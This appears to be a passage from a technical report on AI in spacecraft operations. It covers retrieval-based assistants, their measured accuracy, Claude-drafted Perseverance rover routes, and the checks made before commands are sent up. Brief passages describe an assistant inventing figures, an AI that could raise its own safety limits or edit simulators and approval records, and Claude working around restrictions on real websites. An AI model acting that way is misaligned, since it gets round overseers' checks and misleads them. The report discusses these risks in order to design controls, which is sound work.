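An easier first step is to check whether the AI catches anomalies that the existing rules and operators miss. Suppose the rules and operators caught 90 of 100 past anomalies, and the AI also catches 90. It might catch all ten that they missed, or none of them. Its sensitivity is 90% either way, so the team should also report how many of the ten it caught. The comparison should include injected faults too, because archives leave out anomalies that nobody noticed.

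The safety case also has to define "the same system without it", so the written context should include the number of operators and the checks they perform. Cancelling a check should prompt a review of the argument, as it would for the battery monitor. A favourable comparison is not enough if the remaining risk is too high. Halving a yearly risk of 1 in 50 still leaves 1 in 100, which may be unacceptable when a robotic arm works near astronauts.

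The results from September 2025 leave several defeaters unanswered. The combinatorial tests included almost no normal cases, so the false alarm rate could still be high enough to make operators ignore the monitor. The results also do not show how many anomalies the AI finds that the rules and operators would miss. Model updates raise another doubt because a new version may not behave like the one in the safety case, and Joyce and colleagues expect the time between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. The team can address all three with more software tests. However, better model scores cannot show whether operators will check less carefully because the AI is also monitoring, since that depends on how people behave.

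## How reliable are language-model assistants for diagnosis and procedures?

An anomaly detector gives controllers a flag or a score, which they have to interpret. A language-model assistant does some of that interpretation. Engineers can ask it in ordinary sentences what might have caused a fault or which procedure applies, and it answers in the same way. In published tests, such assistants have scored from 26% to 100%, largely because the tests measured different things. An assistant can score highly on one step, such as calling the right program, and still give wrong advice.

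### How an assistant produces an answer

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program looks through the mission's own documents and passes on the text that seems relevant, so the language model does not need to have learned about the satellite in training. The process usually has these steps:

1. Software splits manuals, procedures and anomaly reports into passages, from a few hundred to about 1,500 words long.
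2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When an engineer asks a question, the same model converts the question, and the program picks the passages with the most similar vectors.
4. In some systems, a slower model called a reranker compares each passage with the question and puts the best ones first.
5. The language model receives the question and the chosen passages and writes an answer.

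Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *p*:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

If *q* is (1, 0) and *p* is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.8. The maximum is 1, when the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity does not depend on whether a procedure is still in force.

Some assistants can also call tools. The model outputs the name of a function, such as one that reads a battery voltage, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. Developers often call an assistant an "agent" if it repeats this cycle and uses each result to choose the next step.

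### Where errors enter

Errors can enter at every step, and prototypes at EUMETSAT illustrate most kinds. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes four assistants, built mainly to help maintain the agency's mission control software. Mofie answers questions from requirements, manuals and problem reports. Fiona turns typed requests into calls to the mission control system or a satellite simulator. Alex works through flight control procedures, and Sara tries to reproduce reported software faults.

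Mofie can introduce errors when it processes documents, before anyone asks a question. Its software removes tables and images, then has a language model summarise the rest before storing it. Mofie therefore cannot find a voltage limit that appears only in a table, and a mistake in a summary will look as if it came from the manual.

The search can then return the wrong passage, such as one about similar equipment on another satellite. One user asked Mofie a question that involved two systems and got steps for the mission control system when they needed steps for the automation software. The answer still helped the user solve the problem.

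The language model can also write something that no passage supports. In another example, no document contained the figures that the user wanted, and Mofie made them up. A model may also disregard a passage. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Space Operations*, Schefels, Hartmann and colleagues report testing this at the German Space Operations Center (GSOC) in August 2023 by giving models a document with false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Germany". Some responses followed the document, some followed what the model had learned in training, and some were refusals to answer. This matters for a satellite with an unusual design, where an answer based on general knowledge instead of the manual would be wrong.

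Tool calls add another kind of error. Fiona once gave an incorrect result when asked for a telemetry parameter late in a long conversation, though it read a parameter correctly in another example. A tool can also return a correct value from the wrong time, such as the last reading before a fault.

Engi, the ground-station assistant that Policella and colleagues describe, has a second model that checks its answers. This model can catch invented claims but not errors in the source documents. Engi also takes in emails and chats while an investigation is still going on, so it could later cite an engineer's guess as evidence. For example, an engineer might write "Gyro B has probably failed" in a chat, which is the mistaken diagnosis that SOHO's controllers made.

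### Prototypes and tools in service

Vicente and colleagues were exploring what the technology could do rather than building production tools. Two of the four Mofie examples they published were satisfactory. In Alex's demonstration, a file fixed the order of the steps, and simple stand-ins replaced the real interfaces. The team says the stand-ins did not affect the outcome, but a stand-in that always responds as expected cannot test what happens when a reading is late or strange, which is when following a procedure gets difficult.

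The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has a prototype closer to flight control. In *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, Campanelli and Hiebl (2025) connected a language model to a NASA satellite simulator and gave it a small library of procedures and command descriptions. They then halved the output of one solar panel. A fixed rule raised an alarm when the battery fell to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24. The assistant found that the solar array voltage was also low, although the satellite was in sunlight. It diagnosed a lack of power and proposed switching off a non-essential unit. The assistant sends commands only after the operator approves them.

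This example covers only one fault, and Campanelli and Hiebl leave measuring diagnostic accuracy to future work. In the published record of its reasoning, the assistant also attributes the low power to "the recently simulated panel degradation", which it could not have known about from telemetry and manuals alone. The record may be an illustration rather than a log, or the model may have been given a hint.

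ESA's root-cause anomaly assistant uses a language model to help flight control teams investigate anomalies. An undated ESA web page lists it as operational on two missions. *Intelligent root-cause investigation and AI-assisted handling tool for flight control teams* (De Canio, Krstova and colleagues, 2024) appears to present the same tool. ESA also has a search tool called OCAI and an incident assistant called AIIA, which includes Engi. *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the later status of both.

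| Tool | Intended users | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| Mofie, Fiona, Alex and Sara (EUMETSAT) | Mainly software maintenance engineers | Prototypes, May 2025 |
| DLR's assistant | Satellite operators | Prototype on a simulator, May 2025 |
| Root-cause anomaly assistant (ESA) | Flight control teams | Operational on two missions |
| OCAI (ESA) | Flight control teams | In use on more than half of the missions at ESA's operations centre, May 2025 |
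| AIIA, including Engi (ESA and GSOC) | Ground-station engineers | "Operational as beta products", May 2025 |

OCAI is the most widely used of these tools and has the narrowest scope. According to ESA's web page, it finds and links information but does not answer questions, so an engineer still reads the original text. The root-cause assistant is operational, so ESA found it useful enough to deploy, but neither that page nor the roadmap paper gives its error rate.

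### What the accuracy figures measure

The 26% comes from GSOC's second test, in January 2024. Four people each set up a model on a laptop, loaded 92 manuals for Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station, and asked the same four questions about its on-board software. A Columbus flight controller compared the answers with a human expert's. Between 26% and 49% of the statements were correct, depending on the question. Across all four questions, 59 statements were correct, 60 were wrong and 36 were off topic. Although the setups were similar, one participant's model produced no correct statements on a question where another's produced five. These were early models with little tuning, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

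*A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, 2026) tested the search and the answers separately. The search test used documents on space debris to compare eight embedding models with BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. BM25 and one embedding model, Qwen2-1.5B Instruct, gave the most consistent results. However, the comparison favours BM25. The researchers had no complete list of relevant passages, so they had rerankers mark the relevant ones among BM25's top 100 for each question, which excluded any relevant passage that BM25 missed.

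Reranking and shorter passages both helped. With passages of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), the language model Llama 3.3 70B judged 42.5% of the top three results highly relevant before reranking and 48.4% afterwards. It judged fewer than 2% completely irrelevant in either case. The assistant's language model will therefore often receive text that is on the right subject but does not fully answer the question.

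For the answers, Belo and colleagues used 60 questions that ESA had prepared about its mission designs. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small model, the right passage each time along with four random ones. It answered 56 questions correctly, compared with three when it had no documents. This is strong evidence that the documents help, but 56 out of 60 is not the score of a complete assistant, because the search could not fail. Suppose a real search found the right passage for 80% of questions, and the model did no better on the rest than it did without documents:

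0.80 × 56/60 + 0.20 × 3/60 ≈ 0.76

The complete assistant would then answer about 76% of questions correctly.

Three of the four errors involved passages that did not name the mission. One question asked for the size of the solar array on ATHENA, a planned X-ray telescope. The passage gave the area as 30 square metres without mentioning ATHENA, so the model reported the information as missing. That error is fairly safe, but with an archive that covers several satellites, a model more prone to guessing could take a figure from the wrong one. Belo and colleagues suggest attaching details such as the mission's name to each passage, which would help with both problems.

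The highest scores come from a power-system assistant called SpaceHMchat. Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System*, tested it with data from a ground rig that reproduces a satellite's power system and can inject faults. The data include 17 types of fault and over 700,000 time stamps. The headline results measure something different at each stage:

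| Stage | Headline result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the operating state | 100% correct conclusions | Whether the decision tree, which engineers wrote, is right |
| Detecting anomalies | Over 99% success in calling tools | Whether the detector that the tool runs is right |
| Locating the fault | Over 90% precision | How many faults the model misses |
| Advising on maintenance | Search takes under three minutes | Whether the advice is right |

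In the first stage, the model follows written steps such as "if the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, the satellite is in sunlight". A perfect score shows that it can reliably apply such rules to telemetry, which is useful but much easier than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. The last stage is the closest to choosing a procedure, and its main reported result is a time. Di and colleagues want junior staff to handle routine cases through the assistant while senior experts take the hard ones, so the people reading its advice may be those least able to recognize when it is wrong.

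### Ten anomalies and two kinds of failure

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, tested decisions rather than document searches. They wrote ten anomaly scenarios for student mission designs, including a Mars navigation network and a group of underwater vehicles. Each scenario gave the model numerical details and a fixed list of options. The study is about AI on board, but a ground assistant could face similar choices.

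Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in eight of ten scenarios, Qwen3-A22B in six and DeepSeek-V3 in five. Eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

The researchers identified two kinds of failure. The first is a poor quantitative trade-off. When the clocks in a swarm of tiny probes had drifted, both Llama and Qwen chose to correct them immediately. The right answer was to tolerate the drift, because the correction would take eight minutes and use more observing time than it was worth. De Curtò and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of operational knowledge and suggest retrieving mission data as a remedy. The second failure is optimism. When a buoy on Saturn's moon Titan had 10% too little power, DeepSeek repeatedly chose to continue the full science programme.

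The researchers also scored a simple rule that always picks the most cautious option, and it got none of the ten right. The 80% score looks impressive by comparison, but the test had no cases where the most cautious option was correct, even though the cautious choice is often correct on a real spacecraft. SOHO's team, for example, would have done far better to leave the spacecraft in safe mode and investigate.

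### Stable answers can be wrong

The same study shows why repeating a question is a poor test of the answer. The researchers gave each model every scenario three times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Decision stability, the share of answers that match the majority answer from the same model at the same temperature, was 0.989 at the lower temperature and 0.956 at the higher one.

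There were 90 answers at each temperature, so those figures correspond to 89 and 86 matching answers. The published table lists a stability of 0.989 for all three models, but that must be a combined figure, because each model gave only 30 answers and the closest scores it could get are 29/30 (0.967) and 30/30 (1.0).

At the lower temperature, the majority decision was wrong in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Only one of the 90 answers (three per combination) differed from its majority, so in at least ten of those 11 cases, an engineer who asked again to check would have received the same wrong answer.

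The models' confidence was no better a guide, averaging 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones. De Curtò and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote among several models, which should help when the models make different mistakes. In the clock scenario, however, two of the three models made the same mistake and would have outvoted the third.

If an assistant gives two contradictory answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, so stable answers are worth requiring. The team still has to measure correctness separately, against answers that experts have checked.

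### Older models and current ones

The models in these tests are old as of December 2026. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024 and Llama 3.3 70B that December, and the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models are also several generations behind. Current models reason much better, including some that an organisation can download and run itself. They would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about the clocks, at least if they had the relevant numbers. The three 2026 studies predate the newest models, so they cannot show how much better those models would do on mission documents. The errors they found show what can go wrong, but the error rates are a poor estimate of how often it would happen today.

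Better reasoning does not help much when the assistant receives the wrong information. An assistant given only an old procedure may have no way to detect that a newer one exists.

### An assistant cites a superseded procedure

Suppose a satellite's star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's attitude from the stars, resets during the night. Version 3 of the recovery procedure restarts it through power line A. Line A has since developed a fault, so version 4 uses line B. The archive contains one copy of version 4, one of version 3 and eight old anomaly reports that quote version 3.

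A controller asks how to restart the star tracker. The search returns five passages, all from the older documents, because they outnumber the newer ones and their wording is just as close to the question. The assistant recommends line A and cites an anomaly report.

| Check | Does it catch the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version control that removes old procedures from the search | Not by itself | The eight reports still quote version 3 |
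| Source display with the procedure's version and date | Yes, if the controller compares it with the current list | The controller can see that version 3 is out of date |
| Link that opens the current procedure | Yes, if the controller reads it | Version 4 specifies line B |
| Test set of past anomalies with updated answers | Yes, if it includes this case | The expected answer is line B |
| Test set with the answers recorded at the time | No | The expected answer is still line A |
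| Second model that checks the answer against the passages | No | The passages do support line A |
| Asking the question again | Probably not | The search returns the same passages |

Someone has to update the test set's expected answers whenever a procedure changes. In earlier years, engineers correctly restarted the star tracker through line A after it reset, but doing so is now dangerous. If the team copies its expected answers from reports of those resets, the test will give the assistant credit for recommending line A and mark the safe answer wrong.

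The best protection is probably for the assistant to identify the procedure and open the current version, instead of writing out the steps itself. That requires a connection to the system that stores the mission's procedures. EUMETSAT's versions of that system had no suitable interface, so Vicente and colleagues exported the procedures to files for Alex to read. An exported copy can go out of date as soon as someone changes the original.

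Comparing the commands with the approved procedure before uplink could still stop the error, provided that the person making the comparison opens version 4.

### Confidential documents and local models

Many control centres cannot send their documents to an outside company. GSOC's rules required sensitive data to stay on its internal network, and it had no private cloud, so Schefels and colleagues ran their models on office laptops. EUMETSAT and DLR also ran models on their own computers. De Curtò and colleagues used a cloud service, but their scenarios were invented and contained no mission secrets.

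Running a model locally limits its size and speed. Mofie was too slow for a chat window, so users submitted each question as a ticket and waited for a reply. That may suit software maintenance, but not a controller with ten minutes of contact left. Engi was built on Llama 3 8B, the same small model that Belo and colleagues tested. A centre with strict confidentiality rules may therefore be using a much weaker model than the well-known ones, and it should test the model it will run.

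Even when the model is kept in-house, an assistant that searches reports, emails and chats could reveal a document to someone without permission to open it. Policella and colleagues limit what users can do according to their role and replace people's names with roles.

### Revalidation after a model change

A team that runs a model on its own computers decides when to replace it, but the supplier of a cloud service may withdraw a version or change the model behind the same name. The contract for a cloud service should therefore commit the supplier to a fixed version and to giving enough notice of any change for the team to repeat its tests.

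A new embedding model can change which passages the assistant's search finds, even if the language model stays the same. Vicente and colleagues chose Mofie's passage length and number of search results by trial and error, so those settings may not suit a different model.

Policella and colleagues have a test laboratory that could support this kind of revalidation. It contains standard questions, annotated source documents and scoring criteria, and runs each question several times because the answers vary. A few runs can still miss an occasional error. If an assistant answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, three runs have a 27% chance of revealing the error, and raising that chance to 95% would take 29 runs.

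The team should compare the old and new versions of the model question by question, because a version with a higher score can still make new errors. Suppose the old version answers 184 of 200 questions correctly and the new one 190. The new version may have corrected 14 errors and introduced eight. If two of the new errors concern recovery from safe mode, the team might reasonably fix those two before replacing the old version.

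The test set should include questions about equipment that differs between satellites and questions that the documents cannot answer. The second kind checks whether the assistant says so when it can't find an answer. Fiona's mistake is a reason to also ask some questions late in a long conversation. Even a perfect score on 200 representative questions would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.5%.

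The documents usually change more often than the model. For example, when version 4 of the star tracker procedure enters the archive, the assistant's answers may change, or fail to change when they should, even though the software is the same. The team should therefore rerun the related questions each time it issues a new procedure.

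## How are AI-drafted commands checked before uplink?

An AI that drafts commands produces new ones, unlike an assistant that retrieves procedures engineers have already written and tested. There is no approved version to compare the new commands with, so the checks before uplink have to find any mistake. The main public example is a pair of drives by NASA's Mars rover Perseverance in December 2025, on routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

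### Two drives on Mars

A radio signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), so nobody can steer a rover in real time. The team can typically send commands at most once each Martian day, or sol. Human planners normally study images of the terrain and choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wanted to find out whether Claude could do this work.

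According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the AI analysed slope data from elevation models and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then critiqued and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL developed for its earlier Mars rovers.

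The engineers then reviewed the plans and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One part of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments.

JPL also ran the commands through its digital twin, a detailed simulation of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. Neither account makes clear whether the engineers reran the simulation after editing the route. They should have, because even a small edit means the new plan has not been simulated.

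After uplink, Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Its self-driving software, AutoNav, steered around obstacles between waypoints. According to the caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, AutoNav could choose routes only inside marked "keep-in zones", and human drivers planned the first stretch of the second drive from the rover's images.

That does not fit well with JPL's summary, which describes the route as AI work "without the input of human route planners". JPL also says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, while Anthropic mentions images that Claude lacked. Together, the accounts suggest that Claude drafted most of the route, people planned part of it and corrected the rest, and AutoNav chose the exact path on the ground.

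### What each check can catch

Commands for any spacecraft go through a similar chain of checks, whether a person or an AI drafted them. The examples here are for a rover.

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and constraints | A misspelt command, or a drive that would use too much power | A well-formed command to drive to the wrong place |
| Simulation | A route that tilts the rover too far on the modelled slope | Soft sand that the model treats as firm |
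| Independent review | A hazard in images that the planner did not use | A hazard that the images do not show |
| Authorisation | A file that changed after the review | A mistake that everyone before had missed |
| Staged execution | Unexpected wheel slip in the first 20 metres | Damage that happens before the rover can stop |
| A way back | A blocked route, if the rover can reverse and try another | Anything irreversible |

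The first check is the easiest to automate. Software compares each command with a dictionary of valid commands and adds up the resources the plan needs. Tech Briefs describes a tool for the Curiosity rover that tracks time, power and temperature while planners build a sequence. This kind of check would have caught the letter O in the thruster command that sent a commercial satellite tumbling.

Human planners also rely on macros, which are tested blocks of commands with a few values to fill in. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team tests the whole library whenever someone proposes a change to one macro. Macro developers also ensure that the commands the macros generate obey the mission's flight rules, which restrict how operators may use the rover. If an AI writes commands from scratch, it loses the benefit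 of this testing. Neither JPL nor Anthropic says whether Claude used the macros.

The review of the sand ripples worked because the reviewers had information that Claude did not. They would have been less likely to find the problem from the same orbital images alone. Teams should therefore give reviewers a separate source of evidence where possible, although how carefully it is used will depend on the reviewers.

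On Mars, the rover checks itself for dozens of faults eight times a second while moving, and for several others about once per metre (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*). A fault stops the drive and blocks further driving commands until the team or the planned sequence clears it. Planners set limits on tilt and suspension angle for each drive, based on the terrain and the simulation.

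These limits proved useful on sol 548, when Perseverance stopped 20 metres into a planned 200-metre drive because its wheels were slipping on a sandy ripple. The planners had set a slip limit of 60%, and the slip was 65.5%, meaning that the rover moved only about 35 centimetres for every metre its wheels turned. This surprised the planners because the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. On sol 551 they raised the limit to 90%, but a second limit, on average slip, stopped the rover again. They revised all the slip settings for a third attempt on sol 555, and the rover got across.

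The planners raised those limits after studying data from the failed attempts. An AI that drafts a whole drive could raise them in a single line of an otherwise ordinary plan, weakening the protection against its own mistakes. Commands that change limits therefore need closer review than waypoints, or the AI should not be able to write them.

AutoNav has a similar weakness. It judges the shape of the ground, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that terrain with a safe shape can still make the wheels slip. Human planners draw keep-in and keep-out zones to protect the rover from hazards AutoNav cannot detect. If the AI that mistook loose sand for firm ground also drew the zones, AutoNav could drive the rover into the sand.

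Driving is a relatively forgiving task for a first trial because the rover can usually stop and wait for new instructions. Stopping doesn't always help, though. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The robotic arm has less protection on board. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), Perseverance's team uses detailed models on the ground to check for arm collisions before the rover executes the movement. An AI-drafted arm command would therefore depend much more on those models being right than a driving command would.

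### How far to trust the simulator

A digital twin tests commands against models of the rover and its terrain. It can show that a command conflicts with the flight software or would drive the rover over a rock in the terrain model, but it can't detect rocks missing from that model.

JPL has not published a technical description of the December simulations, but earlier work indicates what its tools can do. *MLNav* (2022) used a simulator called ENav Sim, which runs a version of Perseverance's navigation software on artificial Martian terrain. Its HyperDrive Sim component models how the rover settles on uneven ground and how much its wheels slip. In slides on the rover's activity planner, JPL calls for a high-fidelity copy of the flight software to check whole sets of commands. These sources do not establish which simulator the December team used.

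The figure of 500,000 variables is weak evidence that the check was thorough. A simulation that recorded 50 quantities at 10,000 moments would also produce 500,000 values, and all of them could be within limits only because the modelled sand was firmer than the real sand. To judge the test, an outsider would need to know what the variables were, what limits JPL applied and how accurately the simulator had predicted earlier drives.

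Perseverance's planners simulate drives on surfaces built from the rover's stereo images and from orbital images. Where the rover has not yet seen the ground clearly, the simulator has to rely on orbital data, the same kind of data Claude used to plan the route. An error in those data could then affect both the plan and the simulation, and the simulation would wrongly confirm the plan.

NASA has a standard for judging such tools, NASA-STD-7009, *Standard for Models and Simulations*. A project first considers how much a decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. It then rates the evidence for the simulation's credibility on eight factors, from 0 to 4. For a rover simulator, the factors in the standard's 2016 revision come to questions like these:

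| Factor | Question about the rover simulator |
|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Did the wheel and soil data used to build it come from good tests? |
| Verification | Does the program solve its equations correctly? |
| Validation | Do its predictions match what happened on real drives? |
| Input pedigree | How good is the terrain data for this drive? |
| Uncertainty | How far off could the predicted slip or tilt be? |
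| Robustness | Does a slightly different slope or soil change the result? |
| History | Has the team used it successfully for similar drives? |
| Management | Does the team control versions and record changes? |

Averaging these ratings would be misleading, because excellent software cannot compensate for a poor terrain map. The ratings also apply to a particular use. A simulator that accurately predicts drives on firm, flat ground may have almost no validation for sandy slopes.

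Suppose engineers compare predicted and actual slip on 50 earlier drives over sand and find that the simulator's prediction was no more than 15 percentage points too low in 95% of cases. If the simulator predicts 40% slip on a new ripple, the actual slip should stay below about 55%. The limit is 60%, so the route is acceptable. If the prediction were 50%, the slip could reach 65% and stop the rover, so the planners should look for another route.

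Perseverance has produced plenty of data for comparing simulator predictions with actual drives. *Learning to Drive on Mars* presents a dataset covering about 500 sols, with camera images and estimates of the rover's tilt and slip. By making this comparison after every drive, a team would learn where its simulator is weakest, including on terrain that an AI planner might choose more often than people do.

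### What two successful drives show

In the December drives, Claude, a general-purpose AI model, drafted rover routes that were good enough to use after human review, simulation and some editing. This is an achievement because the commands had to work with a specialised vehicle on another planet. We cannot tell from these drives how often Claude's drafts would be safe without those checks, or whether they are better than human plans.

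Two successes are also very few. Verma, Maimone and colleagues counted 169 planned drives in Perseverance's first 562 sols. Of these, 148 (88%) finished successfully, 15 ended in unexpected faults, and the rover did not attempt the rest because of problems unrelated to driving. If AI-planned drives had the same 88% success rate, two out of two would succeed 77% of the time:

0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77

A planner that succeeded on only half its drives would still have a 25% chance of succeeding on two out of two. With 95% confidence, two successes in two drives show only that the true success rate is at least 22%. JPL also chose when and where to try the method, so the two drives were not a random sample.

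To learn more without risking the rover, JPL could have Claude plan drives that Perseverance has already made. Experienced planners could then compare the AI and human routes without knowing which was which. The most useful results would be how many drafts the planners rejected, how many edits the others needed, and how many of the errors the simulation would have missed. JPL and Anthropic have published none of these figures for the December drives, and no technical paper on them appears to have come out.

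The claimed time saving also needs to be measured. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that engineers who worked on the demonstration estimate the method will cut route-planning time in half. It is unclear whether that estimate includes time spent reviewing the draft. If a four-hour job became two hours of planning and one extra hour of review, the saving would be a quarter. A team under pressure to achieve the estimated saving might shorten the review.

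JPL doesn't appear to have announced any AI-planned drives since. When Perseverance broke the off-world driving distance record in October 2026, JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described AutoNav as plotting the rover's course between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

Simple Planner, another piece of Perseverance software, took much longer to reach routine use. It lets the rover adjust its schedule when, for example, an activity finishes early. According to slides by JPL (2025), development began in 2016, the test campaign in October 2021 and operations in October 2023. Another JPL presentation describes "first-time activities", in which the team gave the planner increasingly realistic and complex control of the rover on Mars. Simple Planner needs stronger evidence than a drafting tool because it acts without waiting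 for a person. Even so, a similar series of steps would suit AI-drafted drives, perhaps starting with short routes over ground the rover has already crossed.

### Who approves an avoidance manoeuvre

Operators have relied on automated analysis for years to avoid collisions. NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis programme (CARA) provides this analysis for the agency's uncrewed satellites, and NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* describes the process. Software compares the satellites' predicted orbits with those of other tracked objects and calculates the probability of each possible collision. A common threshold for action is a probability of about 1 in 10,000. CARA can also show how the size and timing of a burn would change the risk.

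CARA advises, but the satellite's own mission team decides whether to manoeuvre and approves the burn. CARA's record shows that a clear division of work between an adviser and an approver can last in routine operations. It provides little evidence about the reliability of machine learning, because the calculations are mostly conventional orbital mechanics.

The team also sends its planned new orbit back for screening before the burn, in case avoiding one object would bring the satellite close to another. This check matters more for a satellite than for a rover, because a satellite can't stop and wait for advice. Another burn may correct the orbit, but it uses fuel and may come too late.

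### Restricting what the model can propose

Checking a draft is easier if the AI can express only certain kinds of plan. In *OrbitTAMP*, Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) built a research system of this type for a spacecraft that inspects another at close range. An engineer types a request in ordinary English, and a language model translates it into a structured form. Conventional rules, a separate planner and an optimiser handle the remaining steps.

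In one example, the engineer asks the spacecraft to drift towards the target, spend one orbit near it and withdraw to a point ahead of it, all within five orbits and using as little fuel as possible. The system handles the request in four steps:

1. The language model records the three manoeuvres, the one orbit near the target, the five-orbit limit and the priority on fuel. It leaves everything else blank.
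2. A guard rejects the form if it contains a sequence that the system does not permit. There are 13 types of manoeuvre, with 21 permitted moves between five regions around the target.
3. The planner fills in the blanks. Here it gives the first and last phases 2.5 and 1.5 orbits, for a total of five.
4. The optimiser calculates a trajectory that stays out of a zone around the target. It also checks that the spacecraft would stay out for another orbit if it suddenly lost control.

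The language model never writes a thruster command. If it invents a manoeuvre, the guard rejects it. If it chooses a permitted sequence that has no safe trajectory, the optimiser should find no solution. The optimiser therefore works like part of a safety cage, although its answer depends on the accuracy of its orbit model.

Takubo and colleagues tested the system on 300 commands. The strongest language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, filled in the form exactly right for 98% of them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got 70% to 78% right, depending on the set of commands. A rule-based parser got 92% on familiar phrasing but only 57% on terse, radio-style commands. The researchers generated all the commands from templates, so real engineers might phrase requests in ways that cause more errors.

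A plan can be permitted and safe but not do what the engineer asked. With the rule-based parser, the system produced a valid trajectory for 85% of the radio-style commands but met the original request for only 60%. For the other 25%, the trajectory passed the check but did the wrong thing. GPT-5.6 Terra made far fewer of these mistakes, but the optimiser cannot detect them because it receives only the form, not the engineer's sentence.

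Some misunderstandings could also affect safety. Suppose the engineer asks for a 50-metre keep-out zone and the language model leaves that out. The system would fill in its default of 30 metres, and the optimiser would confirm only that the trajectory respects the 30-metre limit. The engineer should therefore see the completed form beside the original request before approving the plan. For safety limits, it would be even better if the engineer entered the number directly.

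JPL could restrict a rover planner in a similar way. The AI could choose waypoints inside zones people had drawn and fill in values for approved macros, but it could not change slip or tilt limits. This would rule out some useful routes, but reviewers would have fewer kinds of error to look for.

### Separating the AI from the uplink

All these checks assume that a draft cannot reach the spacecraft until a person releases it. Telling a model "do not send commands" is a weak way to ensure this, because the model may misunderstand the instruction or work around it to finish its task. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

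Technical controls should therefore enforce the separation. The AI needs permission to read mission data and save a draft, but it should have no password, signing key or network connection that lets it send commands. It should also be unable to edit the simulator, the limits or the approval record. Otherwise it could get a bad plan approved by changing the checks, even without access to the uplink.

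An engineer's approval should apply only to the exact file they reviewed. The software can calculate a short digital fingerprint of that file, called a cryptographic hash. If a 12-metre drive is later changed to 21 metres, the hash no longer matches and the uplink system rejects the file. A late human edit, such as the one at the sand ripples, would also require a new approval.

The team should test the barrier by trying to send a harmless command to a simulator from the AI's account, and repeat the test whenever it gives the AI a new tool. JPL's and Anthropic's write-ups do not describe how they kept Claude separate from the uplink in December.

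## Do human controllers catch the AI's mistakes?

Many projects rely on an engineer who can refuse a command and is often the last check before uplink. ECSS accepts some operational procedures as compensating provisions, and the MDA Space safety case depends on operators who keep checking the robotic arm when the AI flags no problem. According to an article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law and technology publication, the mere presence of a human is not a sufficient safeguard for AI in general.

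The satellite charging adviser would have to be much more reliable if people caught fewer of its mistakes. If other checks stopped 95% of its dangerous recommendations, the mission could tolerate one dangerous recommendation in every 2,500. If the only other check were an engineer who stopped 57% of them, the share of wrong diagnoses that students caught in an experiment described below, the mission could tolerate only about one in 21,000.

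### Complacency and automation bias

Operator complacency means that people check less themselves because they rely on a machine to do it. Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Both can lead to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

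Complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. Improving a detector may therefore weaken the human checks that catch its remaining errors.

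### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the most relevant experiments, which were done in Berlin with a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. In the simulation, valves leak or stick and sensors fail. When an alarm goes off, the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair, while also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and answering connection checks.

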